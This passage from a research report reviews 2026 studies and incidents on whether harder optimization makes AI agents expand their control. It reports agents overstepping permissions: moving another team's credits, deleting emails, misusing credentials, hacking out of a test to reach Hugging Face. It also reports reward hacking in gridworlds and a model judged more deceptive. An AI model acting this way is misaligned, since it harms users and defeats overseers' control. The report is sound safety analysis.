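One proposed remedy is to select less aggressively. In soft best-of-n sampling, the system draws n answers and picks one at random, giving a higher probability to answers with higher proxy scores. A setting λ controls how strongly the scores count. At λ = 0 all n answers are equally likely, and at very high values the method becomes ordinary best-of-n sampling. The best λ is the one at which, among the answers the system picks, a higher proxy score no longer goes with higher true quality. In one experiment, where the proxy score and true quality disagreed only in the top 5 percent, a well-chosen λ gave about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary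 best-of-n sampling from about 50 samples onward. When a reward model was always at odds with true quality, it was best to ignore its scores.

Another method picks a random number from a Poisson distribution, draws that many answers, and keeps the best. It has one setting to adjust and comes very close to the ideal solution under a KL penalty, with a difference in KL divergence of at most 0.007 when scores are evenly spread.

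To find the right setting for any of these methods, the developer needs a sample of answers with true scores, which could come from a slower and more accurate judge. Such a sample can reveal common flaws in a reward model, but it is much less likely to include rare, dangerous plans that extend an agent's control. If one plan in a million is of this kind, a sample of 60,000 has only about a 6 percent chance of containing one, so the developer would probably choose a setting without ever seeing one. A quantilizer's bound doesn't require an example of a dangerous plan, but the developer still has to know that such plans are that rare.

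## What experiments and incidents with language-model agents show

A quantilizer's guarantee is useful only to a developer who knows how rarely ordinary plans extend an agent's control. In 2026, several research groups counted how often language-model agents do things their users didn't allow. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can issue a command, read the result and decide what to do next. Most counts cover out-of-scope actions, which are steps an agent takes toward its task that nobody authorized. Some of these actions extend the agent's control, such as taking money from another team's budget, while others are only careless, such as deleting the wrong file.

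### More training

If harder optimization makes an AI seek power, further training toward a score might have the same effect. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and finally with reinforcement learning on problems in areas such as math and coding, where a program can check the result.

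Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 written scenarios about topics such as shutdown, self-copying and deception. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a case of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored the same answers as a second judge.

| Stage of training | Cases among 76 answers | Rate | Agreement between the judges |
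|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference tuning | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 65.8% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 69.7% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Of the 16 cases added between the first stage and the peak, 10 came from preference tuning, before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 was measured on a single copy of the model. The count was 26 at step 175 and 29 at step 275, so part of the peak may be chance.

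The fall from the first stage to the last has better support. Thirteen scenarios produced a case at the first stage but not at the last, and three changed in the other direction. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2 percent of the time. The abstract reports p-values of 0.015 and 0.03, while the main text reports 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same two tests. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent.

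The bigger problem is that one judge, Gemini, may have given nearly every answer a score close to 0, in which case the rise and fall would exist only in GPT-4o's judgments. Alparslan and colleagues describe the judges' average agreement of 69 percent as moderate. But in four rows of the table, the agreement is exactly 100 percent minus the rate that GPT-4o found, and in the other three it is within three points of that. For both the first copy and the last, the average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score. Near-zero scores from Gemini would produce both patterns.

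Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). OLMo-3-7B-Think reasons before it answers, so if later copies reasoned for longer, the limit may have cut off more of their plans before either judge read them.

The scenarios also only let the model describe steps, not take them. In one, it has to organize a climate conference that influential skeptics plan to attend, and the prompt invites it to include steps that people might not notice. A model could describe such a step without being inclined to take it, or omit one that it would take as an agent.

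Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a program that checks only math or code gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources. If so, the narrow scope of the training goal would explain the late fall. But all the copies come from a single training process, so the study can't test that explanation.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models on scores that omit part of the designer's goal. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, into text. In several of these games, the agent sees one reward while a hidden reward measures what the designer wants. In Boat Race, for example, the agent is meant to drive laps around a track and earns visible reward by crossing arrow tiles. Without training on the game, GPT-5-mini began stepping on and off a single arrow and made no further progress.

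When Çağatan and Zhao trained four open models on the visible reward, that reward rose, but the gap between it and the hidden reward widened. The pattern held in models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They argue that this happens because the models start out competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly and settle on it before discovering the safe one.

The two studies are compatible. OLMo's training rewarded correct solutions, which the test didn't measure, whereas the gridworld models trained on the flawed score itself. More optimization therefore made the flaw matter more in the gridworlds, as in the railway example of Cross and colleagues. Neither result is much evidence about control expansion, because a written scenario contains nothing to take over and a gridworld contains very little.

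### More reasoning on each task

A developer can also make a trained model reason for longer, which is similar to increasing the amount of search discussed in section 1. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared low and high reasoning effort on the same tasks.

Researchers developed 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions into 286 tasks with simulated email, files and other services. Each task comes with a list of actions the user hasn't authorized, and the agent can always finish the task without taking them. In an example from their paper, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them itself.

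Four models attempted every task at both levels of effort and in three harnesses, the programs that run a model in a loop and supply its tools. Of the 6,864 runs, 19.2 percent included an action on the list. Another model judged the runs, and a human reviewer agreed with 97 of 100 sampled verdicts.

The rate was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. Changes within the 12 combinations of model and harness ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

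An average effect of zero could result from two opposing effects that cancel out. More reasoning can help an agent notice that it lacks permission, but it can also lead the agent further from the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort often kept exploring when it should have finished, and 22 percent of its runs reached the limit of 35 steps. In one of those runs, the user wanted a target figure from the agent's workspace. The agent searched other folders, opened a private finance file and ran out of steps.

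Çağatan and Zhao also varied reasoning effort, but only for GPT-5-mini in Boat Race. Its hidden reward was 12.7 at medium effort and 21.2 at high effort, so it drove better when it reasoned longer.

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is limited as evidence about optimization strength because a more determined agent had little to gain by leaving the permitted route. That route was always open, and three of the four models finished about 95 percent of their tasks. The result suggests that longer reasoning doesn't by itself make agents overstep, but the comparison didn't test what longer reasoning does when the permitted route fails.

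### When the permitted route is blocked

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents seven jobs on simulated computers, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent can scale down the team's services or request an extension, but a tool also lets it move credits from another team, which requires the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to save a model's training progress before a cost-control program ends the run, but it could instead disable that program.

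Several of these shortcuts are control expansion as defined in section 1, because the agent takes over money, accounts or shutdown controls not mentioned in its goal. This makes the study more relevant to this report's question than most of the others.

Each of the ten models did every job three times in each of eight versions. The models used the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Each row of the table covers 210 runs. The paper gives the counts for the first and last rows, and the others follow from the differences and the total it reports.

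| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| As baseline, but someone is monitoring the agent | 6 |
| As baseline, but the rule about the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential language | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
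| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing the importance of success did not raise it. The 86 cases behind the overall rate of 5.1 percent include 18 in which the agent had permission and another 37 in which it had no official way to finish. In the first five versions, where the official route was open and nobody had clearly permitted the shortcut, the rate was 3 percent.

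Agents with permission used a useful shortcut 17 times and a useless one once. This is good evidence that they take shortcuts because of what the shortcuts achieve, rather than trying every tool they find. It supports what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, at least for these jobs, but it doesn't show whether an agent would pursue the same means for many different goals.

A blocked route resembles the power cut in the heated room because the usual response stops working. But necessity alone doesn't determine what an agent does. The agents didn't use the shortcut in 173 of the 210 blocked runs, and the results varied greatly by model. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none.

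In the cloud-credits job, two models found the same route blocked and responded in the two ways Simon described. GPT-5.5 in effect lowered its aspiration level, reporting that the team was still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 widened its search and moved 500 credits from the other team, noting that the finance department could sort it out later. Agents typically seem to widen their search only after ordinary methods fail. A review of the logs confirmed 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of them the agent had tried the official route first.

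I think the lack of effect from high stakes is only weak evidence against optimization strength as an explanation. The official route still worked in the high-stakes versions, and agents finished 98.9 percent of their jobs across all the versions with an open route, so a shortcut could hardly improve their chance of success. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't combine high stakes with a blocked route, where a stronger optimizer would have the most to gain. With only four cases in each version, they could also have missed a doubling of the rate.

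Telling an agent that success is critical may not make it optimize harder. If higher stakes multiply all of a maximizer's utilities by ten, it makes the same choices as before. For the Boltzmann optimizer in section 1, the same change is equivalent to multiplying k by ten. Nobody knows whether a sentence in a prompt has a comparable effect on a language model.

In the blocked version, an agent can use the shortcut only if it can get around the block, so some models may have a low rate partly because they lack the skill.

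A small follow-up tested three remedies on the two Gemini models, using the three jobs with the most cases. Without a remedy, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 with each remedy: a general reminder to report problems instead of breaking rules, a specific prohibition in the prompt, and a tool for reporting the blocked route. The tool also widened the goal's tolerance, because the scoring accepted an honest report as finishing the job. But the reminder worked equally well without changing what counted as success, so wider tolerance may not be why the tool helped.

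### Telling agents what is off limits

In studies of agents, "scope" usually means the files, accounts or systems the agent is permitted to access. This is a limit on means (section 4), not goal scope.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested whether agents stay within their permissions when those permissions aren't stated. In a typical scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains temporary files and the only backup of some passwords. Seventy-six scenarios had two versions, which differed only in whether they included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. The table shows how often Claude Code, a coding agent, took an out-of-scope action with each of three underlying models.

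| Underlying model | With the statement | Without the statement |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The 17.1 percent for GLM-4.6 is 13 scenarios. All three differences are statistically significant, but they probably overstate the usual effect. In a larger benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, files and other details, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points and was no longer significant. Qu and colleagues describe the effect in the first set as an upper bound from an especially sensitive group of scenarios. In addition, when the test without the statement was repeated, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 6.6 percent instead of 21.1, which would remove most of the difference for that model.

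The choice of agent program made a larger and more consistent difference on the 500 scenarios.

| Underlying model | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.7% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 11.8% | 6.6% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 12.8% | 13.5% | 13.1% | 4.5% |

OpenHands asks before it continues, while the other three are more permissive by default. It also finished slightly more of its tasks than they did, so asking doesn't seem to have made it less useful. The user's goal and the underlying model are the same across each row, so an agent's reach can change a great deal without any change in the goal. The comparison doesn't isolate which feature of each program is responsible.

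These rates include many actions that are careless but don't extend control, and a few that may not be errors. Two people reviewed a sample of runs, including 25 that the automatic rules had flagged, and confirmed 19 of those flags. All the rules' mistakes came from one category of scenario, which also had the highest rates in Claude Code and Codex CLI.

Results were mixed in the categories closest to control expansion. In a repeat of the benchmark, no program was found to have obtained administrator rights or installed something to keep itself running in the scenarios designed to elicit those actions, though Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring can miss some kinds of action. Claude Code collected or misused passwords and other credentials in 27 percent of the relevant scenarios, and OpenHands did so in 10 percent. Obtaining a password counts as control expansion by the definition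 in section 1.

For *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 security-testing tasks that an agent can finish only by breaking the stated rules. In one task, the agent has to find a code in a helpdesk ticket that its account can't open. It could read the ticket by reassigning the ticket to itself, but the client has forbidden changes to ticket ownership. Eight models attempted each task with and without such rules.

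| Model | Finished without rules | Finished by breaking the rules | Broke the rules at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 39.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 24.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 13.3% |

Stating the rules clearly helped, reducing the share of tasks that agents finished from about 50 percent to 16 percent across all eight models. Whether the rules came as a casual message or a formal document made no consistent difference.

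The last column depends partly on violations that a model flagged in the logs of unfinished tasks. The model was too strict, since a human expert confirmed only 36 of the 50 flagged violations in a sample. After correcting for this, Caldwell and colleagues put the rate at about 23 percent for Opus 4.8 and 62 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

Opus 4.8 could finish more of the tasks than Sonnet 4.6 but broke the rules less than half as often. Trinity and Nemotron were equally capable on these tasks, yet Nemotron broke the rules almost twice as often. Section 1 likewise distinguished intelligence from optimization strength, since a capable agent may still stop early. But ScopeBench doesn't measure optimization strength directly, and the models may differ in how they weigh a client's rules rather than in how hard they pursue the goal.

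In 46 runs, an agent obtained the secret code by breaking the rules and then didn't submit it. In some of these runs, the agent recognized that it had gone out of scope and spent its remaining steps looking for a permitted solution. Someone who checked only the final answer would have thought these agents had followed the rules.

Caldwell and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for situations where a permitted route exists. Their overall rate of 39 percent is about twice the 19 percent that Zhang and colleagues found when a permitted route was always open. The direction of the difference is consistent with the effect of blocked routes in *Instrumental Choices*, but the comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and most of the models differ.

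Zhang and colleagues also found that agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort level and task type. But the agents chose when to ask, so they may have asked more often in runs where they were already being cautious, and asking may not have reduced overstepping.

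### Strength and scope in one experiment

None of these six studies varies optimization strength and goal scope together. Most of them leave goal scope alone altogether.

| Study | What it changed | Could an agent succeed within its permissions? |
|---|---|---|
| Alparslan and colleagues | Amount of training | No actions to take |
| Çağatan and Zhao | Amount of training; separately, the stated goal | Yes |
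| Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning effort, harm and source of pressure | Yes |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Stakes, permission and the official route | Yes, except in the blocked version |
| Qu and colleagues | Stated permission and agent program | Yes |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Stated permission | Only without the rules |

Çağatan and Zhao trained models on the visible reward and also tested what happens when the prompt states the goal. Their standard prompts don't state one, so an agent in Boat Race has to work out that it should drive laps. Telling one large model to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22, while a reasoning version of the same model reached 48 without being told. They conclude that stating the goal doesn't remove the failure. It did, however, close more than half of the gap between the two models.

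This test varies whether the goal is stated, so it still doesn't compare a narrow goal with a wide one. Çağatan and Zhao also used different models in this test than in the training experiment, so the results can't show whether a clear goal matters more or less as training continues.

Zhang and colleagues increased reasoning effort while a permitted route was open, and Caldwell and colleagues closed the permitted route but didn't vary effort, so neither study tested the effect of more effort when the permitted route is closed. If stronger optimization extends an agent's control mainly when ordinary methods fail, neither experiment would have shown it.

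A direct test could ask one group of agents to heat a single room until that evening and another to heat every room in the building for a month. Half of each group would work at low reasoning effort and half at high effort, all with the same tools and permissions. The power would fail in half of the runs. The researchers would count how often the agents took over the electrical controls, which neither goal mentions.

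Such an experiment would need many more runs if the power stayed on than if it were cut. If the agents take the controls in 2 percent of low-effort runs with the power on, researchers would need roughly 1,100 runs at each level of effort to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 4 percent. That is about five times as many runs as each version of *Instrumental Choices* had. If a power cut raises the rate to 18 percent, about 90 runs at each level would be enough to detect a doubling to 36 percent. With or without a power cut, researchers would need more runs to test whether the effect of effort differs between the narrow goal and the wide one.

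### Incidents

Real incidents show that such actions also happen outside these simulations, but the reports have no comparison group. Qu and colleagues mention two incidents with coding agents. In 2025, an agent from Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased PocketOS's production database and its backup. Both agents did serious damage during ordinary work, but destroying data is different from gaining control over it.

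In July 2026, OpenAI agents extended their control much further. While taking a test of their hacking ability, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later reported that many of the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had communicated with one another and joined the attack.

Caldwell and colleagues give the example of an agent under evaluation that leaves its test environment to look for the answers. METR describes the motive slightly differently, finding that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, not at stealing the answers.

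If METR is right, the agent resembles the broomstick that can't be sure its cauldron is full. An agent that doesn't know how a test measures success can reduce its uncertainty by studying the scoring program, even if that program has nothing to do with the skill being tested. The task was a scored test, not an instruction to gain power over other companies, so giving an agent a limited task doesn't guarantee that its reach will stay limited.

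The breach is weaker evidence that hard optimization was the cause. The test called for hacking, so the agents were already looking for ways into computer systems, and the barriers around them failed. The agents also communicated, so those that joined didn't decide independently. Separating these explanations would require repeating the test with less effort, fewer agents or a scoring method the agents already understood.

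The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has since studied unrequested attacks in full simulation, where the same task can be run several times. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running without the company's usual filters against hacking, completed attacks on targets outside its task more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did.

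Here the newer model went out of scope more often, whereas in ScopeBench the more capable Opus 4.8 did so less often than Sonnet 4.6. Astra may optimize harder than Sol, or it may be better at completing an attack that both models would attempt. Comparing how often the models complete an attack can't distinguish between these explanations.

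## Whether competition would displace mild optimizers

A mild optimizer can protect a building's power supply only if the manager installs one. An objection to satisficers, quantilizers and similar designs is that competition would push managers, and the companies that supply them, toward stronger agents. The objection has three premises:

1. Agents that optimize harder do better at whatever buyers or rivals reward.
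2. To whoever deploys such an agent, the gain is worth more than the accidents it causes.
3. Nobody can make every competitor hold back.

If all three premises are true, mild designs should gradually lose ground. But a premise can be true for one kind of competition and false for another. Developers compete for customers and investment, deployed agents compete for continued use, and sometimes an opponent works directly against an agent's goal.

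### Why tools tend to become agents

The objection resembles the independent writer Gwern's argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only supplies information, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent AI acts by itself. Gwern expects people to prefer agents because a person who has to approve every step becomes the slowest part of the process.

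Suppose a maintenance job takes an AI nine minutes and a person needs one more minute to approve it. Dropping the approval makes the job about 11 percent faster. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, its part takes about five seconds, and dropping the approval makes the job 12 times as fast. The person may also start to make the results worse. Gwern reports that in chess tournaments where people played with computer help, players increasingly lost through human mistakes from around 2007, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

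Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, since a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. An agent can also imitate a tool by only communicating, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it learns when not to act. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool AI asked for the best plan may recommend that its owner put it to work, because it is the owner's most effective resource. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, AI companies are already building agents because their users want them.

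The argument so far compares tools with agents, not mild agents with strong ones. A room assistant that takes the first adequate heating plan is an agent, and it doesn't have to wait for approval. It may be faster and cheaper to run than a maximizer because it stops searching earlier. Gwern's argument about delay applies mainly to safeguards that require an agent to ask for approval before acting.

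The argument about imitation carries over better, since a maximizer can copy any satisficer's plan. But a buyer benefits only if the maximizer's score matches what the buyer wants, and for the coding agents in section 6 that match got worse as the search went on.

### Selection among deployed agents

Competition can change which agents are common even if nobody sets out to build a dangerous one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases this claim on three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three, since companies customize them differently, build new versions from old ones, and copy the most successful designs.

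Hendrycks expects agents with weak constraints to spread faster than those with strong ones. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second has every option the first has, plus some profitable illegal ones. He grants that companies have economic reasons to make AI safer, but argues that demand for performance has outweighed them. Developers moved from programs whose rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that perform better but are much harder to understand.

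He supports the argument with the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If z is an agent's optimization strength and w is the number of copies it leaves, the equation is:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance in the first term is positive if stronger agents leave more copies. The second term covers changes between an agent and its copies, such as retraining that makes a new version milder.

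Suppose half of all agents are strong and half are mild, and a strong agent leaves 1.02 copies for every copy a mild one leaves. The strong share rises to 50.5 percent after one generation and to 99 percent after about 230. Reaching 99 percent takes four and a half years if users replace their agents weekly, but less than ten days if a new generation appears every hour. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually be much shorter than an hour. At the start, developers could offset the rise by retraining one strong agent in 100 to be mild in each generation.

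The equation holds whatever the traits are, so it can't show whether stronger agents leave more copies. That depends on why people copy an agent. Hendrycks lists usefulness as one reason, but also merely appearing useful and being hard to switch off. His example about the law concerns limits on an agent's means rather than its optimization strength, and a satisficer could have weaker limits than a maximizer.

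Competition may also widen goals. Hendrycks expects companies to replace instructions such as "make this layout more efficient" with "find new ways to make money", and to give their agents bank accounts and authority over staff. Even a mild optimizer would then influence much more of the world, though its new goal would cover some of that influence.

### When an opponent chooses the disturbances

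When nobody was trying to make the room cold, the assistant in section 3 that could deal with everything except power cuts failed on one day in 1,000. If a saboteur wants the room cold and can cut the power, the same assistant fails on every day the saboteur chooses.

So a weakness can now matter even if it is rare. By the law of requisite variety, the assistant needs a response to every distinct disturbance the saboteur can produce if it is to stay within its tolerance, even though its goal still covers only one room. Controlling the saboteur's access to the building may be easier than preparing for each possible attack, so a narrow goal can give an agent a strong reason to expand its control.

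Randomness can help a mild optimizer in such a contest. Suppose a security agent can guard only one of two doors each night, and a thief knows how the agent chooses. If the agent always guards the higher-ranked door, the thief will use the other one, but if it chooses at random with equal odds, it stops the thief half the time. A quantilizer's random draw could help in this way, but only if its base distribution gives suitable odds. A maximizer that understood the game would also randomize.

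Tolerance can also prevent some contests. If one assistant has to keep a shared room at exactly 19 degrees and another at exactly 20, each has a reason to take control of the radiator from the other. If the first accepts 18 to 20 degrees and the second accepts 19 to 21, both can leave the room at 19.5.

When a contest is unavoidable, a strong optimizer doesn't necessarily need a wide range of actions. A chess program can search millions of positions even though it can only move pieces. Similarly, a company could let an agent search hard for attacks on its network but allow it only to block traffic and alert staff. However, the attacker may use an agent without such limits, and the company would then have to accept some losses or allow its own agent more actions.

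### How much performance buyers need

In many tasks, improving performance beyond a certain level is worth little. Of the heating plans in section 6, checking the thermometer every hour works 96 percent of the time, while taking over the electrical controls almost never fails. The stronger plan prevents about 15 more cold days a year. That benefit might not justify a generator for an office, but it could for a room that stores vaccines.

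Gwern gives an example of jobs arriving at a set of queues. Sending each job to the shorter of two randomly chosen queues greatly reduces the longest expected delay compared with choosing one at random, but comparing three or more adds much less. Gwern uses this to show the value of being able to choose at all, but it also shows that mild optimization can be nearly as good as searching for the best option.

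In other tasks, performance has no such ceiling because only the best competitor gets the reward. If several trading programs try to buy the same underpriced share, the fastest one gets it, and a slightly slower one earns nothing from that trade, however good it is by ordinary standards. The premise that stronger optimizers do better is therefore much more convincing for trading than for heating.

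Restraint doesn't always reduce performance either. In the comparison of coding agents in section 8, the program that asked before continuing finished slightly more of its tasks than the others. That is only one comparison, and none of its tasks required an agent to exceed its permissions.

Buyers can reward restraint only if they notice it. An agent that exceeds its permissions and reports only the finished work looks more capable than one that stops to ask. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a more hopeful view of how safety can spread through a market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is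 one company leader's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism doesn't require anyone to sacrifice profit for long.

### Who pays for accidents

Whether a strong agent is profitable depends on how much of the damage its user has to pay for. Suppose each job is worth 1, and a strong agent earns 0.02 more per job than a mild one. It also causes one extra accident per 1,000 jobs, and each accident does 100 units of damage.

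| Share of the damage the user pays | Accident cost to the user per job | Strong agent's net advantage to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | −0.08 |

When everyone's losses are counted, the strong agent does 0.08 more harm than good per job in every row. If other people bear most of that harm, competition still favors the strong agent. Liability rules can change this by making the user or the developer pay for the harm.

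Liability deters a company less when the damage exceeds what it can pay. If accidents were ten times larger and ten times rarer, the expected damage would still be 0.1 per job. But a company that can pay only 50 units before going bankrupt would expect to lose 0.005 per job, so it would still prefer the strong agent. Users may also misjudge the risk. At the original accident rate, about 82 percent of businesses that run 200 jobs each would never see one of the extra accidents and might conclude that the strong agent was better.

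OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the closest real test of this premise in 2026, because the company had to weigh an agent's persistence against its restraint. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests and tended to exceed its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

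The model had also improved in a way that buyers would notice. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within what the model was permitted to do.

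The more persistent model overstepped more, which partly supports the objection, but persistence may not be the cause, because other parts of the model's training may have changed too. OpenAI also decided that the improvement wasn't worth the risk of releasing the model, which is evidence against the premise that performance always outweighs accidents. However, the decision followed the Hugging Face breach, when another accident could have been especially damaging to the company, and OpenAI is still refining the model, so it hasn't stopped pursuing persistence.

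Accidents had already disrupted OpenAI's business. After another agent got around a network restriction on September 20, the company stopped training, evaluating and running its most powerful models with tools until it had added further precautions, Mint reported in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that OpenAI was also delaying its stock-market listing while it continued its safety work. They quoted Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, who wants people to judge AI as they judge airlines, by punctuality and the absence of crashes. If customers judged AI that way, a mild agent's record would help sell it.

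### Whether rivals can hold one another back

A developer might prefer a world of mild agents and still release a strong one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the standard model of this problem to AI companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. With invented payoffs, the choice might look like this:

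| | Rival releases a mild agent | Rival releases a strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| You release a mild agent | You get 3, rival gets 3 | You get 0, rival gets 4 |
| You release a strong agent | You get 4, rival gets 0 | You get 1, rival gets 1 |

A strong agent always earns its developer 1 more than a mild one, so both companies release strong agents and earn 1 each instead of the 3 they would each earn with mild agents. Suppose both agree to release only mild agents, with a fine of 2 for breaking the agreement. If inspectors catch more than half of violations, the expected fine exceeds the gain, and each company does better with a mild agent whatever its rival does. With a fine of 10, inspectors need to catch only more than 10 percent.

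The main evidence on whether companies are in this position comes from decisions about slowing AI development. This evidence bears only indirectly on mild optimization, because a company can develop mild agents quickly or strong ones slowly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

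Anthropic had already changed its policy for a similar reason. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that pledge. The company argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, no competitor is close, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the prisoner's dilemma is hardest to escape.

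When it explained the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave some evidence against the objection. The company had introduced one demanding set of safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy. It warned that stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some stopped trusting such promises from any AI company. If they are right, voluntary restraint is likely to last only while it requires little sacrifice.

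In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked the industry to slow down together. Anthropic committed by itself only to the first of his three steps, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The other two, limits shared by companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, depend on others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the first step. Elon Musk also backed the plan, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research.

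Agreement among company leaders to slow down doesn't force their companies to do it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He wants governments to change what the market rewards. But President Trump opposed a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

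Governments and companies have taken some further steps since then. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. On December 3, the White House met the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines they agreed to:

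| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls on their models |
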